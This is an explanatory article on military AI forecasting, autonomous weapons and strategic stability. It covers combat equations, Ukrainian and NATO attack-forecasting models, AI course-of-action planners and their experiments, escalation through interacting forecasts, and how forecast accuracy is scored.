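# Military AI forecasting and autonomous systems that fight each other: how they work and what they do to strategic stability

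## Forecasts, autonomous weapons and strategic stability: the basic ideas

Military AI forecasting uses software to estimate what an enemy will do, such as where its drones will strike tomorrow, whether its ships are gathering for an attack, or how many missiles it will own in five years. Autonomous weapons find and attack targets without a person choosing each one, and some of them, such as drones that intercept other drones, exist mainly to fight other machines. Armed forces are acquiring both at once, which gives a new form to the old question of whether two rivals who each want to avoid a war can end up in one because of how they prepare for it.

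Armed forces have used AI for decades. The US military used the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to plan transport and supply in the 1990s, and the Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to pick out targets in surveillance data, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from Harvard's Belfer Center. By 2026, software that sifts intelligence and helps find targets had been used in several wars, NATO and Ukraine had worked on models that forecast attacks, and countries were already using weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune. *Code, Command, and Conflict* still classes software that predicts engagements and their outcomes "with extreme precision" as hypothetical.

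### Forecasting, recommending and acting

A forecast is a stated probability or estimate of a future event or quantity, such as "there is a 20 per cent chance that troops will land on the island within two days". "Tension is rising" is not a forecast, because it names no event that anyone could check later. A forecast does not determine the response. A general told that the chance of a landing is 20 per cent might send reinforcements, telephone the other side's headquarters or wait for better information.

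Choosing among those is a separate job. Software called a decision-support system helps by analysing data and recommending options to a commander, who decides. It works on courses of action, which are candidate plans, for one's own side or the enemy's, that the software can simulate and compare. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can reason, plan and act through written output, can both draft and rank such plans.

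Ranking plans requires a judgement of how bad each outcome would be, which no forecast contains. In an illustrative example, reinforcing an island counts as 1 unit of harm, losing it counts as 20, and reinforcements would certainly prevent the loss. Reinforcing is then the better choice whenever the chance of a landing is above 1 in 20. At 20 per cent, the software will recommend it by a wide margin, even though the landing will probably never happen. The calculation also leaves out how the enemy would react to seeing the reinforcements.

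Acting means carrying out a choice without a person. *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (Madhavan and Sahu, 2024), written for the Indian think tank Takshashila, divides the field slightly differently, into analytical, predictive and operational roles. Analysis finds patterns in data that sensors have already collected, prediction estimates what comes next, and operation carries out the task. The survey lists decision-support systems as an application rather than as a separate role. But recommending should be a separate role, because it is where people can most easily believe they are in charge when they are not.

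Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for errors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, links it to overconfidence: people often expect too much of a new technology and stop checking its output. An unnoticed error matters little when a calculator splits a restaurant bill, but it could matter a great deal when an algorithm looks for missile launches. A commander who approves every recommendation within seconds is formally making the decisions, but in practice the software makes them. For similar reasons, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that selects targets should count as part of the weapon.

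### Autonomous weapons and the person in the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the US definitions are based mainly on what the human operator does, so a fairly simple device can count as autonomous even when a very advanced one does not.

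Three familiar weapons show the range:

- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve each action. The crew of a Reaper drone, sitting at a ground station, picks the target and fires the missile.
- **Human on the loop:** a person watches and can stop the weapon. The Phalanx gun on US warships can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile on its own while the crew keeps the power to halt it. A missile skimming the waves leaves too little time for anything else.
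- **Human out of the loop:** nobody supervises the attack. Israel's Harpy, a decades-old design, circles over an area and dives onto an enemy radar that starts transmitting. Its operators choose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar.

A homing missile steers itself, but the Department of Defense calls it semi-autonomous when a pilot fires it at a chosen aircraft, because an operator selected the target. A weapon is also semi-autonomous if the operator selects a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks. A weapon that selects its own targets from a whole class, such as all tanks of one model, is autonomous.

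Governments took much longer to settle on a common description. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, described a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed a text. Shortly before its adoption, the group's chair said in a session transcribed by the UN that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons depends on how a weapon is *intended* to work, so a drone with a hunting mode that its owners never mean to switch on might be classified differently under the two approaches.

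According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, revised US targeting doctrine anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That shift would move the human from *in* the loop to *on* the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

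All these categories describe weapons. The American directive explicitly excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a surveillance drone and a model that forecasts enemy attacks both fall outside it. A country could keep a person in the loop for every shot it fires and still position its forces before the fighting starts based on a forecast that no one examines closely.

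### Strategic stability

Strategic stability, a term from nuclear strategy, is a condition in which rivals feel no pressure to strike first or to build up arms against each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats the lack of pressure to strike first as the essential part. Under its definition, if both sides want to avoid war, neither feels pushed into attacking, even in a crisis. War can still happen, but only if at least one side deliberately chooses it.

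This is called crisis stability, and it depends less on how friendly the two governments are than on how their forces are equipped and positioned. If each side parks all its aircraft on one open runway, whoever attacks first can destroy the other's planes on the ground, and both governments know it. Each is then tempted by pre-emption, which means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is about to come. Concrete shelters remove much of that temptation because a first strike would no longer disarm the other side. Nuclear powers seek the same safety through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. States that are sure of theirs have less reason to take risks with AI.

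Arms-race stability concerns what happens over years, rather than over the hours of a crisis. It holds when neither side sees a reason to answer the other's purchases with larger ones of its own. A single purchase can improve one kind of stability and harm the other. If a country buys a thousand interceptors to protect its airfields, it is under less pressure to act quickly in a crisis, which improves crisis stability. But its rival may conclude that its own missiles will no longer get through, and order twice as many.

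The rival's reaction is an instance of the security dilemma, in which measures one side takes for its own defence look threatening to the other, which responds in kind. The political scientist John Herz named it in 1950. Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Armed drones meet the second condition, since a drone that can guard a coast can usually also raid one. As for the first, *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) lists a change in the balance between offence and defence among the ways military AI could make the world less stable. It is unclear which side that change would favour, because AI improves defences too.

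Inadvertent escalation is an increase in violence caused by deliberate acts whose effect on the other side was not foreseen. For example, a general might send drones to the border to reassure a frightened garrison, and the neighbouring country might mistake them for the first wave of an invasion. An accident, by contrast, is something nobody intended, such as a drone crossing the border because its navigation failed.

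### One day in the strait

Blue and Red are invented countries on opposite sides of a strait. Both claim a small island in the middle, where Blue keeps a garrison. Each country has a forecasting system, a fleet of armed autonomous drones and automated defences that can shoot down anything that flies at them. Neither government currently wants a war. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

At six in the morning, Blue's software *forecasts* a 20 per cent chance that Red will land troops on the island within two days, up from 3 per cent. The forecast rose because four Red supply ships left port together overnight and Red's patrol drones bunched up near the island. The ships were leaving for an exercise, and the drones bunched up by chance. Red's commanders know that Blue tries to predict their patrols, so they use a mixed strategy: they choose among the routes at random with fixed probabilities,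 which keeps an opponent from predicting the choice. Random choices sometimes cluster, and Blue's software cannot determine whether a cluster is deliberate.

By eight, Blue's decision-support system has compared several courses of action and ranked first a plan to move missile launchers and forty drones forward to the island. The commander approves. This *counter-move* is a sensible precaution by the earlier arithmetic, where anything above 5 per cent justified reinforcement. To Blue, it looks purely defensive.

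Red's satellites detect Blue's launchers moving forward, and Red's forecasting system updates its estimate of the risk of attack. The system starts from a 2 per cent chance that Blue will attack in any given week. Its designers assumed that Blue would move launchers forward before 80 per cent of attacks, and old records show the same movement in 10 per cent of quiet weeks. On these figures, 1,000 weeks would include 20 with an attack, 16 of them with launchers moving, and 980 quiet weeks, 98 of them with launchers moving. Launchers would therefore move in 114 weeks, and an attack would follow in 16 of those, so the estimate rises from 2 to 14 per cent.

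But the records date from before Blue had a forecasting system. Blue now moves its launchers whenever its software gives a warning, which happens in perhaps 40 per cent of quiet weeks, or 392 of the 980. The right answer is therefore now 16 in 408, about 4 per cent. Blue's software has exposed Red's model to distribution shift, a change in the world that makes a model's training data a poor guide to current conditions.

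Red's commanders see the 14 per cent forecast and respond as Blue did. They disperse their launchers, send drones towards the island and switch their air defences from a mode in which a person approves each shot to one in which a person can only stop the firing. Blue's system detects these moves and raises its forecast from 20 to 45 per cent. To Blue's staff, the morning's warning seems to be coming true, although most of what they now see is Red's response to Blue dispersing its launchers. Each side's forecast has prompted moves that the other side's system uses as evidence for its own forecast.

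*Escalation* can begin here in two ways, one of them quick. Suppose drones from both sides are circling a few kilometres apart and a single Blue drone strays. Red's defences shoot it down, and Blue's remaining drones, programmed to return fire, attack the launcher that fired. Several exchanges could pass before an officer on either side has understood the first. A flash war is a hypothetical conflict that escalates like this, through automated reactions, before people can intervene.

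The slower way starts in the two headquarters and can happen without a stray drone. Red's generals believe that an attack may be coming and that their launchers will not survive it, so they start to discuss pre-emption. Blue's generals, who have seen the 45 per cent figure, are discussing it too.

Even if both sides pull back by evening without firing, their analysts will have counted more enemy drones around the island than ever before. Each country includes those counts in its forecast of how strong the other will be in five years, and bases its next drone order partly on that forecast.

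## How a machine forecasts a battle

At six in the morning, Blue's software put the chance of a Red landing at 20 per cent. To produce such a number, a forecasting system collects sensor data, estimates what forces the enemy has and where they are, projects how the situation could develop, and ranks the possible outcomes by likelihood.

The data might be radar echoes, drone video, intercepted radio signals and reports that soldiers type in. Software has to work out what each item shows, and which items show the same thing. For example, a radar might pick up a ship at six o'clock, and ten minutes later a drone might film a ship 5 kilometres farther west. A ship travelling at 30 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in ten minutes, so the two sightings are probably of one ship. If the sightings were 20 kilometres apart, one ship would have had to travel at 120 kilometres an hour, so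 there must be two.

Ukraine's DELTA system does this sorting on a large scale. It combines drone and camera footage with battlefield reports into one picture that commanders open on a tablet or phone, according to Dnes.bg's *Украйна разработи с НАТО AI модел*, and a module called Vezha can mark Russian equipment within seconds. Many sightings are false. A Ukrainian general says in Ukrinform's *Deputy commander-in-chief of AFU* that the country's filters remove up to half of the false targets, so at least half remain. Recognition models also become outdated as the enemy changes how it hides, so they need a constant supply of new battlefield data, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

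The next step is projection. Blue's system may detect four Red supply ships two hours from the island without being able to tell whether they will go there. It can simulate the next two days 1,000 times, varying the ships' choices between runs. If the ships join an exercise in 700 runs, land troops in 200 and resupply a Red base in 100, the system ranks the exercise first at 70 per cent, then the landing at 20 per cent and the resupply at 10 per cent. If the software misclassified empty ships as loaded in an earlier step, that error affects every run, so adding more runs will not correct it.

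The list also depends on how often the program sends the ships to the island. That frequency can come from records of Red's past actions or from a simulation of the plans open to Red's commander. The oldest method for forecasting the fighting itself is a pair of equations.

### Equations of combat

Frederick Lanchester in Britain and M. Osipov in Russia worked out these equations independently during the First World War. What is now Lanchester's square law applies to two forces that fire aimed shots at each other from a distance, so that every unit can hit any enemy unit. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting and how good they are at it:

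dB/dt = −rR  and  dR/dt = −bB

B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red units still fighting, and b and r are the numbers of enemy units that a single Blue or Red unit destroys per minute. The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two forces change. Multiplying the first equation by bB and the second by rR makes their right-hand sides identical, so bB² − rR² stays the same throughout the battle. Blue wins if this quantity is positive, and Red wins if it is negative.

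In an illustrative battle, 1,000 Blue units fight 800 Red ones, and each unit destroys a hundredth of an enemy unit per minute. In the first minute Blue loses 8 units and Red loses 10. Red now has fewer units shooting, so Blue's losses slow down while its lead grows. After about 110 minutes Red has lost all 800 units and Blue has lost 400. Blue has 600 left because 1,000² − 800² = 360,000, and the square root of 360,000 is 600.

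The squares reward concentration. If Red's 800 units arrived as two separate groups of 400, Blue would beat both and finish with about 825. They also mean that quality has to make up a lot of ground to compensate for numbers, and that a forecast can flip when quality gets close to doing so:

| Effectiveness of a Red unit (Blue unit = 1) | 1,000² − effectiveness × 800² | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360,000 | Blue wins with 600 left |
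| 1.5 | 40,000 | Blue wins with 200 left |
| 1.6 | −24,000 | Red wins with about 122 left |

(In the last row, Red's survivors are the square root of 24,000 ÷ 1.6.) Red wins if its effectiveness is above 1.5625. An analyst who put it at 1.5 when it was really 1.6 would be wrong by less than 7 per cent but would predict the wrong winner. A small miscount can also reverse the result. At an effectiveness of 1.5, Red would win with 817 units, only 17 more than the 800 Blue's analysts counted.

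The method needs only two counts and two measures of effectiveness to produce a winner, the losses and a duration. But nobody can measure effectiveness before a war nearly as precisely as forecasting a close contest requires. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) reviews several attempts. The American colonel Trevor Dupuy tried to rate a force's fighting quality from leadership, training, morale, surprise and many other factors, but South African mathematicians later found discrepancies in his formula. The analyst Joshua Epstein built a more dynamic model in 1985. In response, a US congressional publication stated that no such model could predict the outcome of a real conflict.

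The counts can be inaccurate too. Gallitelli recalls that US units in Vietnam exaggerated the number of enemy dead to please their superiors, who used that number to measure progress. A model given these reports would have shown an enemy close to collapse.

The equations still have some use. Gallitelli also cites Christopher Lawrence, who used a database of 752 battles to defend force ratios as a guide to outcomes. In 2017, many US Army combat simulations were still based on variants of Lanchester's equations. An officer using the equations can also see which input determines the result.

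They suit some weapons badly, however. Missiles and attack drones tend to arrive in bursts, and the defender can shoot them down, so analysts use a different calculation that subtracts the interceptions from each salvo. Its results are also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If Red fires 40 missiles and Blue can stop 36, four get through. If Red fires 44, eight get through, so a 10 per cent larger attack does twice the damage.

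### Patterns learned from past data

A learned model does not need a theory of combat. Its developers start with records, such as where enemy drones struck on each of the past 300 days, what the weather was, and where the forces were. They train the model until its output closely matches the records, then test it on days they held back from training. Suppose Red's drones have struck one crossroads about eight times a day in calm weather and three times in strong wind. If tomorrow will be calm, the model can forecast eight strikes, perhaps with a range of 4 to 13, without representing why wind matters. Blue's commander then moves the fuel trucks away from the crossroads.

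The method is general enough to use on very different subjects. Talia Beech, a technical adviser at Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops new capabilities, built a model to study where endangered birds concentrate and how many there are. She then applied it to military movement. "In simple terms, the birds are now Russian forces," she says in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026). The model follows patterns of activity across an area instead of tracking individuals, and it should show analysts how dense that activity is and which way it is heading. In June 2026 NATO was integrating the model into DELTA, which had more than 200,000 users.

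Ecologists' methods for counting animals suit military forecasting up to a point. Ecologists rarely see every bird, so they often estimate the total from a partial count. If observers normally spot one bird in four, 30 sightings suggest about 120 birds. An analyst who sees 30 trucks must likewise estimate how many there are in total. But soldiers, unlike birds, may take cover because someone is counting them, or change their route because someone has predicted it.

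A second model, Model 13, forecasts drone attacks directly. Ukraine's armed forces developed it with Allied Command Transformation and the support of JATEC, a joint NATO–Ukrainian centre in Poland that studies the lessons of the war. They presented it in Vilnius in October 2026. It uses past data, the weather and the current battlefield situation to forecast where, when and how intensely Russian drones will operate near the front, and which types Russia will use, according to LB.ua's *Україна та НАТО розробили ШІ-моделі для прогнозу атак БпЛА* (2026), which cites a defence ministry release.

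Antena 3's *Ce este „Modelul 13”, sistemul AI dezvoltat de NATO* reports, citing a JATEC representative's interview with Business Insider, that the model divides a band between 5 and 50 kilometres from the line of contact into cells. Prime's *ИИ-оракул для ВСУ* (2026), a Russian state agency's account of the same interview, places the band on Ukraine's side of the line. For each cell, the model estimates the next day's strikes and reconnaissance flights, the level of threat, whether the threat is rising or falling, and a range of possible values. People deciding where to park vehicles can read the output like a weather map. The range is valuable because a commander might treat "eight strikes, give or take one" very differently from "somewhere between none and thirty".

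The ministry promised forecasts with a "high probability" of being right and said that the developers had tested the model on real data. Kommersant's *Атаки российских дронов на Украину спрогнозируют с помощью ИИ* noted that the ministry did not publish an accuracy figure or the period the data cover. A test on past data would show only how well the model forecasts what Russian forces did in that period. In mid-October the ministry called the model ready for integration into Ukraine's systems, and Antena 3 later reported that front-line troops had started using it.

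Learned models become unreliable when the enemy stops behaving as it did in the records, which is another case of distribution shift. If Red buys a drone that flies well in strong wind, Blue's windy-day forecast of three strikes will be dangerously low until enough windy days have passed to retrain the model. The records can also be misleading because they contain only the drones that someone detected. If Blue has ten sensors around one town and none around the next, its model will forecast more drones at the first town, whether or not Red prefers it. Acting on a good forecast can also distort the records. Once Blue has moved its fuel trucks away from the crossroads, Red's drones find nothing to hit there, and Blue records the day as a false alarm.

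American software had helped to forecast where Russia might attack next in Ukraine, according to Novyny.LIVE's *США испытывают в Украине искусственный интеллект, который прогнозирует атаки россиян*, which relayed a New York Times story from April 2024. But it was unclear whether this was enough to regain the initiative, and Russia was adapting.

### Simulating many courses of action

If Blue has never closed the road through the crossroads, its records cannot show how Red would respond to a closure. Simulation addresses such questions by playing possible plans for the two sides against each other, using a set of rules to determine what happens. It then ranks the plans and lists the possible outcomes of each.

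In 2007, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to forecast a battle while it was being fought, through a programme called Deep Green. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid* describes how it was meant to work. The commander would sketch a plan on a map while explaining it aloud, and software called Commander's Associate would turn the sketch into a detailed course of action. A fast combat model, Blitzkrieg, would combine this with options for the other forces and generate many possible futures. As reports came in from the real battle, Crystal Ball would discard futures that had become improbable and prompt the commander for new options to suit where the battle seemed to be heading. DARPA also hoped to reuse work from RAID, an earlier programme for predicting enemy moves.

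The software had to discard futures because there were too many to follow. If each side has three options at each of five decision points, there are nine combinations at every point and 9⁵, or 59,049, possible futures. Real battles offer far more, and they don't proceed in turns as chess does. In USC Information Sciences Institute's *Beyond Chess*, project researcher Paul Cohen explains that units on both sides move continuously and a commander sees only part of the battlefield. Cohen's team handled the continuous movement by having the software jump ahead to the next moment that required a decision, such as when two units were about to meet. The commander's limited view was harder to avoid. In the team's test game, the human player had to enter both his own plan and what he expected his opponent to do, so the resulting futures depended partly on his guess.

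DARPA noted at the time that leaders in the field generally did not want courses of action from a machine, so Deep Green's software would at first only vary the ones that people had drawn. Armed forces have since become much more willing to accept them. Together with Model 13, Ukraine and NATO presented Model 32, a prototype that generates artillery plans. It takes in the mission, the available guns and ammunition, and the firing positions. According to UNN's *Ukraine and NATO have developed AI models for predicting UAV attacks*, it discards options that logistics, ballistics or range make impossible, then scores and ranks the rest. Six guns, five positions and four kinds of shell give 120 combinations, which a computer can check far more easily than a tired officer can. The steps that the ministry described do not include a simulated enemy response, so a high rank means that a plan suits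 the guns and the target, but the guns may still not survive that response. In October 2026 Ukrainian units were testing the prototype.

A senior Ukrainian air defence commander worries that Russia's growing use of AI to plan drone and missile attacks could greatly shorten the time it takes to plan each strike, according to Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026).

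### Plans from language models

LLMs removed the need to specify every option in advance. The US Army Research Laboratory developed an early example, COA-GPT. According to the summary in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), a user gave it the mission as text or an image, and the system added military doctrine to the LLM's instructions and returned courses of action within seconds. The Army took a later version to a large exercise in California in July 2026, where leaders could direct the AI by drawing on a shared map, much as DARPA had imagined. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* still calls the system a testbed and gives no results.

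The US Air Force has published results from DASH, a series of experiments in 2025 that compared planning tools with officers. It is unclear from accounts of the experiments how many of the tools used LLMs. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports a general's estimate that in the second experiment, software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense (2025) reported this as about 400 times faster, which is correct for plans produced per second, while the waiting time fell by a factor of 120. Not all of the plans would have worked, though the software was about as accurate as the people, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

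Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and an officer who spent one minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours to find them all. Checking becomes the slowest step, and a hurried officer may be tempted to skip it.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment the best tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were "viable and tactically valid". People took around 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans passed. The contest suited the machines in several ways. The colonel in charge said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems,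 about 20 pages of new material and heavy time pressure. The winning company had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written briefings for its software beforehand. Human staff added the effects of bad weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* explains the 97 per cent as, in essence, a measure of whether a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. A plan can pass that test and still lose to an enemy who does something clever, so the figure should not be read as a chance of winning. The article also warns that such tools could produce elegant plans with hidden flaws when intelligence is incomplete or an enemy sets out decoys.

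Generating options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for turning a problem into an executable plan, which may be why claims about whole planning processes are more modest. Scale AI advertises its military planning agents under the title *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. Tools are nevertheless moving into use. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which War on the Rocks describes as continuously scanning intelligence and turning it into options for commanders within seconds.

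A harder test is to run the plans against a simulated opponent. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, asked several LLMs to plan an air raid in a two-dimensional simulator. Bombers and escorting fighters had to destroy a target inside layered air defences, against an opponent that used a trained model to predict where the aircraft would go. Success rates varied so widely that a commander could judge little about a plan from knowing only that an AI wrote it. Averaged over an easy and a difficult setting, plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 49 per cent of the time and plans from Qwen3-Max-Thinking 3 per cent. A system that divided the work among agents that found routes, assessed threats and coordinated the aircraft reached 61 per cent.

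Judging the plans from their text was less reliable than simulating them. An LLM that read seven plans ranked one of them fourth, but in the simulation that plan suffered severe losses and came sixth, which was also where human experts had ranked it.

The most awkward result for anyone who wants a ranked list concerns the simulated enemy. Huang and colleagues ran seven plans against three versions of the defending side and recorded how often each plan succeeded. Three of the seven show the problem:

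| Plan | Enemy without a prediction model | Enemy with a basic prediction model | Enemy whose model gives priority to important aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 62% | 90% | 53% |
| Plan 3 | 84% | 50% | 53% |
| Plan 7 | 78% | 80% | 73% |

Plan 3 was the best of the seven against the first enemy and the worst against the second, while Plan 1 was the reverse. Plan 7 was the best against the third. The aircraft and the target were the same each time, so the programmers' choice of opponent changed the recommendation. Huang and colleagues suggest that decoys may have misled the basic model, which would explain why an enemy equipped with it did worse against Plan 1 than an enemy with no prediction. If Blue has to choose one plan without knowing which enemy it will meet, Plan 7 looks like the sensible choice because it never does badly. Scores against only one simulated enemy would not show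 this.

The forecast also depends on how thoroughly the software searches for the enemy's best reply. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, held Blue's plan fixed in each of 50 invented scenarios and varied Red's response. Blue won 46 times when the program drew a single Red response at random, and 41 times when it drew eight and used the best. Blue's average advantage kept shrinking as the number of responses rose to 16, so software that stops searching early will overestimate Blue's advantage. The experiment used simple random plans instead of LLM-generated ones and decided the winners with a Lanchester-style calculation, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

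The US Air Force plans to use the same AI tools for both sides in its wargames, according to Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis (Losey 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Niewood concedes that the service does not really know how to include the fog of war, even for its own side. Niewood hopes that simulating commanders' personalities will help, but cautions that adversaries may think differently. Using one planner for both sides makes those differences easy to miss. For example, a planner trained on Blue manuals that advise against landing troops without air cover will seldom generate such a landing for Red, even if Red's generals are willing to try one.

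## How accurate military forecasts are

One outcome is very little evidence of whether a probability was right. If Blue's software gives a 20 per cent chance of a landing and Red's ships then sail home, the forecast may still have been right. Testing the software requires scoring many of its forecasts and comparing the average score with that of other methods on the same events.

### Scoring a probability

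The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

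Because of the squaring, confident mistakes cost a great deal, and forecasters do best by reporting what they actually believe. If the true probability of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when p equals q. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when the stated probability is right. If the true chance of a landing is 20 per cent, an officer who says 20 per cent will score 0.16 on average. One who says 50 per cent to be cautious will average 0.25, and one who says zero to avoid sounding alarmist will average 0.20.

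A forecasting system can score well without being useful. Suppose, for illustration, that Red lands troops in one week out of 100. Software that always answers "0 per cent" will average 0.01, which looks excellent, but it will never warn of a landing. A score therefore means little until someone compares it with the score of a simple rule, or of competent people, on the same events.

### Predicting enemy moves in a simulated city

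In 2005 DARPA compared RAID, the enemy-prediction programme that it later hoped to reuse in Deep Green, with a human staff. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes how a Blue commander fought simulated urban battles with 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles against Red's 20 teams of insurgents. Five experienced wargamers controlled the insurgents and could move them as they liked. The commander fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID predicting Red's moves over the next half hour and once with two intelligence experts and two operations experts predicting them. The Red players did not know which they were facing and could not tell afterwards.

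RAID predicted where Red's teams would go more accurately than the staff, whose average error was twice as large. Deception was harder for both to detect. Red attempted nine feints, and RAID spotted four while the staff spotted three.

RAID had a much smaller effect on the battles themselves. Each battle was scored on progress towards the objective and on casualties, and the commander did better with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs. If RAID made no difference, a result at least this good would still occur about 24 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence. In the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Halving the error in predicted positions therefore came with a gain of about 4 per cent in the score, if any.

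Both sides in these battles also had complete and accurate information about where everyone was. In later RAID tests, described in Kott and Milks (2016), *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, Blue started with information on only 20 to 25 per cent of Red's force and had to estimate where the rest were hiding. The researchers measured the error by drawing a circle around each estimated position and widening the circles until they contained half of Red's real positions. The radius was 76 metres or less for 60 per cent of RAID's estimates, compared with 115 metres or less for the same share of the staff's.

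That result concerns where Red's fighters were at that moment, so it does not show that RAID could predict their next moves from poor information. Some of the staff's error may also have come from slow updating, because people kept moving during the battle and the staff produced new estimates only about every 15 minutes. The log recorded RAID's estimates every minute.

### Forecasting deaths in real wars

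The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) forecasts deaths in armed conflict for governments and aid agencies. In 2023 it invited other researchers to compete, and thirteen teams entered. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) set out the rules and listed the models before the forecast period began, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcomes. The teams had data up to April 2024 and had to forecast deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025, for countries worldwide, for squares about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East, or for both.

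The organisers wanted a range of possible values with a probability for each, because an average can hide the danger. A place with a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths next month and a 99 per cent chance of none has an average of 1.2 deaths. A place where one or two people die every month can have the same average, but only the first place might be close to a massacre.

Most places are peaceful most of the time, which makes simple rules hard to beat. In the VIEWS data, 87 per cent of monthly observations for countries and 99 per cent of those for squares were zero. In an earlier VIEWS contest to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of fighting in places that had been peaceful.

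The new challenge seemed to be heading for the same result. As of February 2025, a benchmark called Conflictology was ahead of every team's model for both countries and squares, according to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that runs the challenge. Conflictology bases its forecasts on each place's past deaths. These standings were provisional, with months of the contest left and a full evaluation planned for afterwards.

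A team at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich built one of the strongest models for the squares. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) tested it on the years 2018 to 2023, and it beat a set of benchmarks based on conflict history by small margins. They argue that the margins understate the improvement because almost any model gets the peaceful squares right, and those squares dominate the average, so a large improvement where people are fighting barely changes it. Their models ranked worse than the benchmarks in countries without violence but clearly better in countries with it.

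I would be wrong to rank the models by score alone, and a warning system has a more basic reason not to.

A forecast that repeats each place's history, as Conflictology does, can rank first in the table but cannot predict the first month of a new war, when a warning would be most useful.

Mittermaier and colleagues also conclude that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia. For the first half of 2023, the VIEWS system forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, in a pattern like a blurred copy of the previous year's fighting. Only seven squares had that many deaths. Another model, which looks for similar patterns in past conflicts, forecast eight such squares, although coming close to the right number is easier than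 picking the right squares.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

LLMs can attempt forecasts for which nobody has built a specialized model, such as whether a government will close a shipping lane by August. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares LLM forecasts with those of superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Several AI systems likely matched the superforecasters in July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

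Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series, including share prices and a database of armed conflict, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall, but this does not show that they were equally accurate. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41 per cent of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values for the others were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

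The institute cautioned that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment used to compare them with answers to newer questions becomes less reliable over time. It also noted that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the margins of error overlap so much that the results fit parity between AI and superforecasters better than an AI lead.

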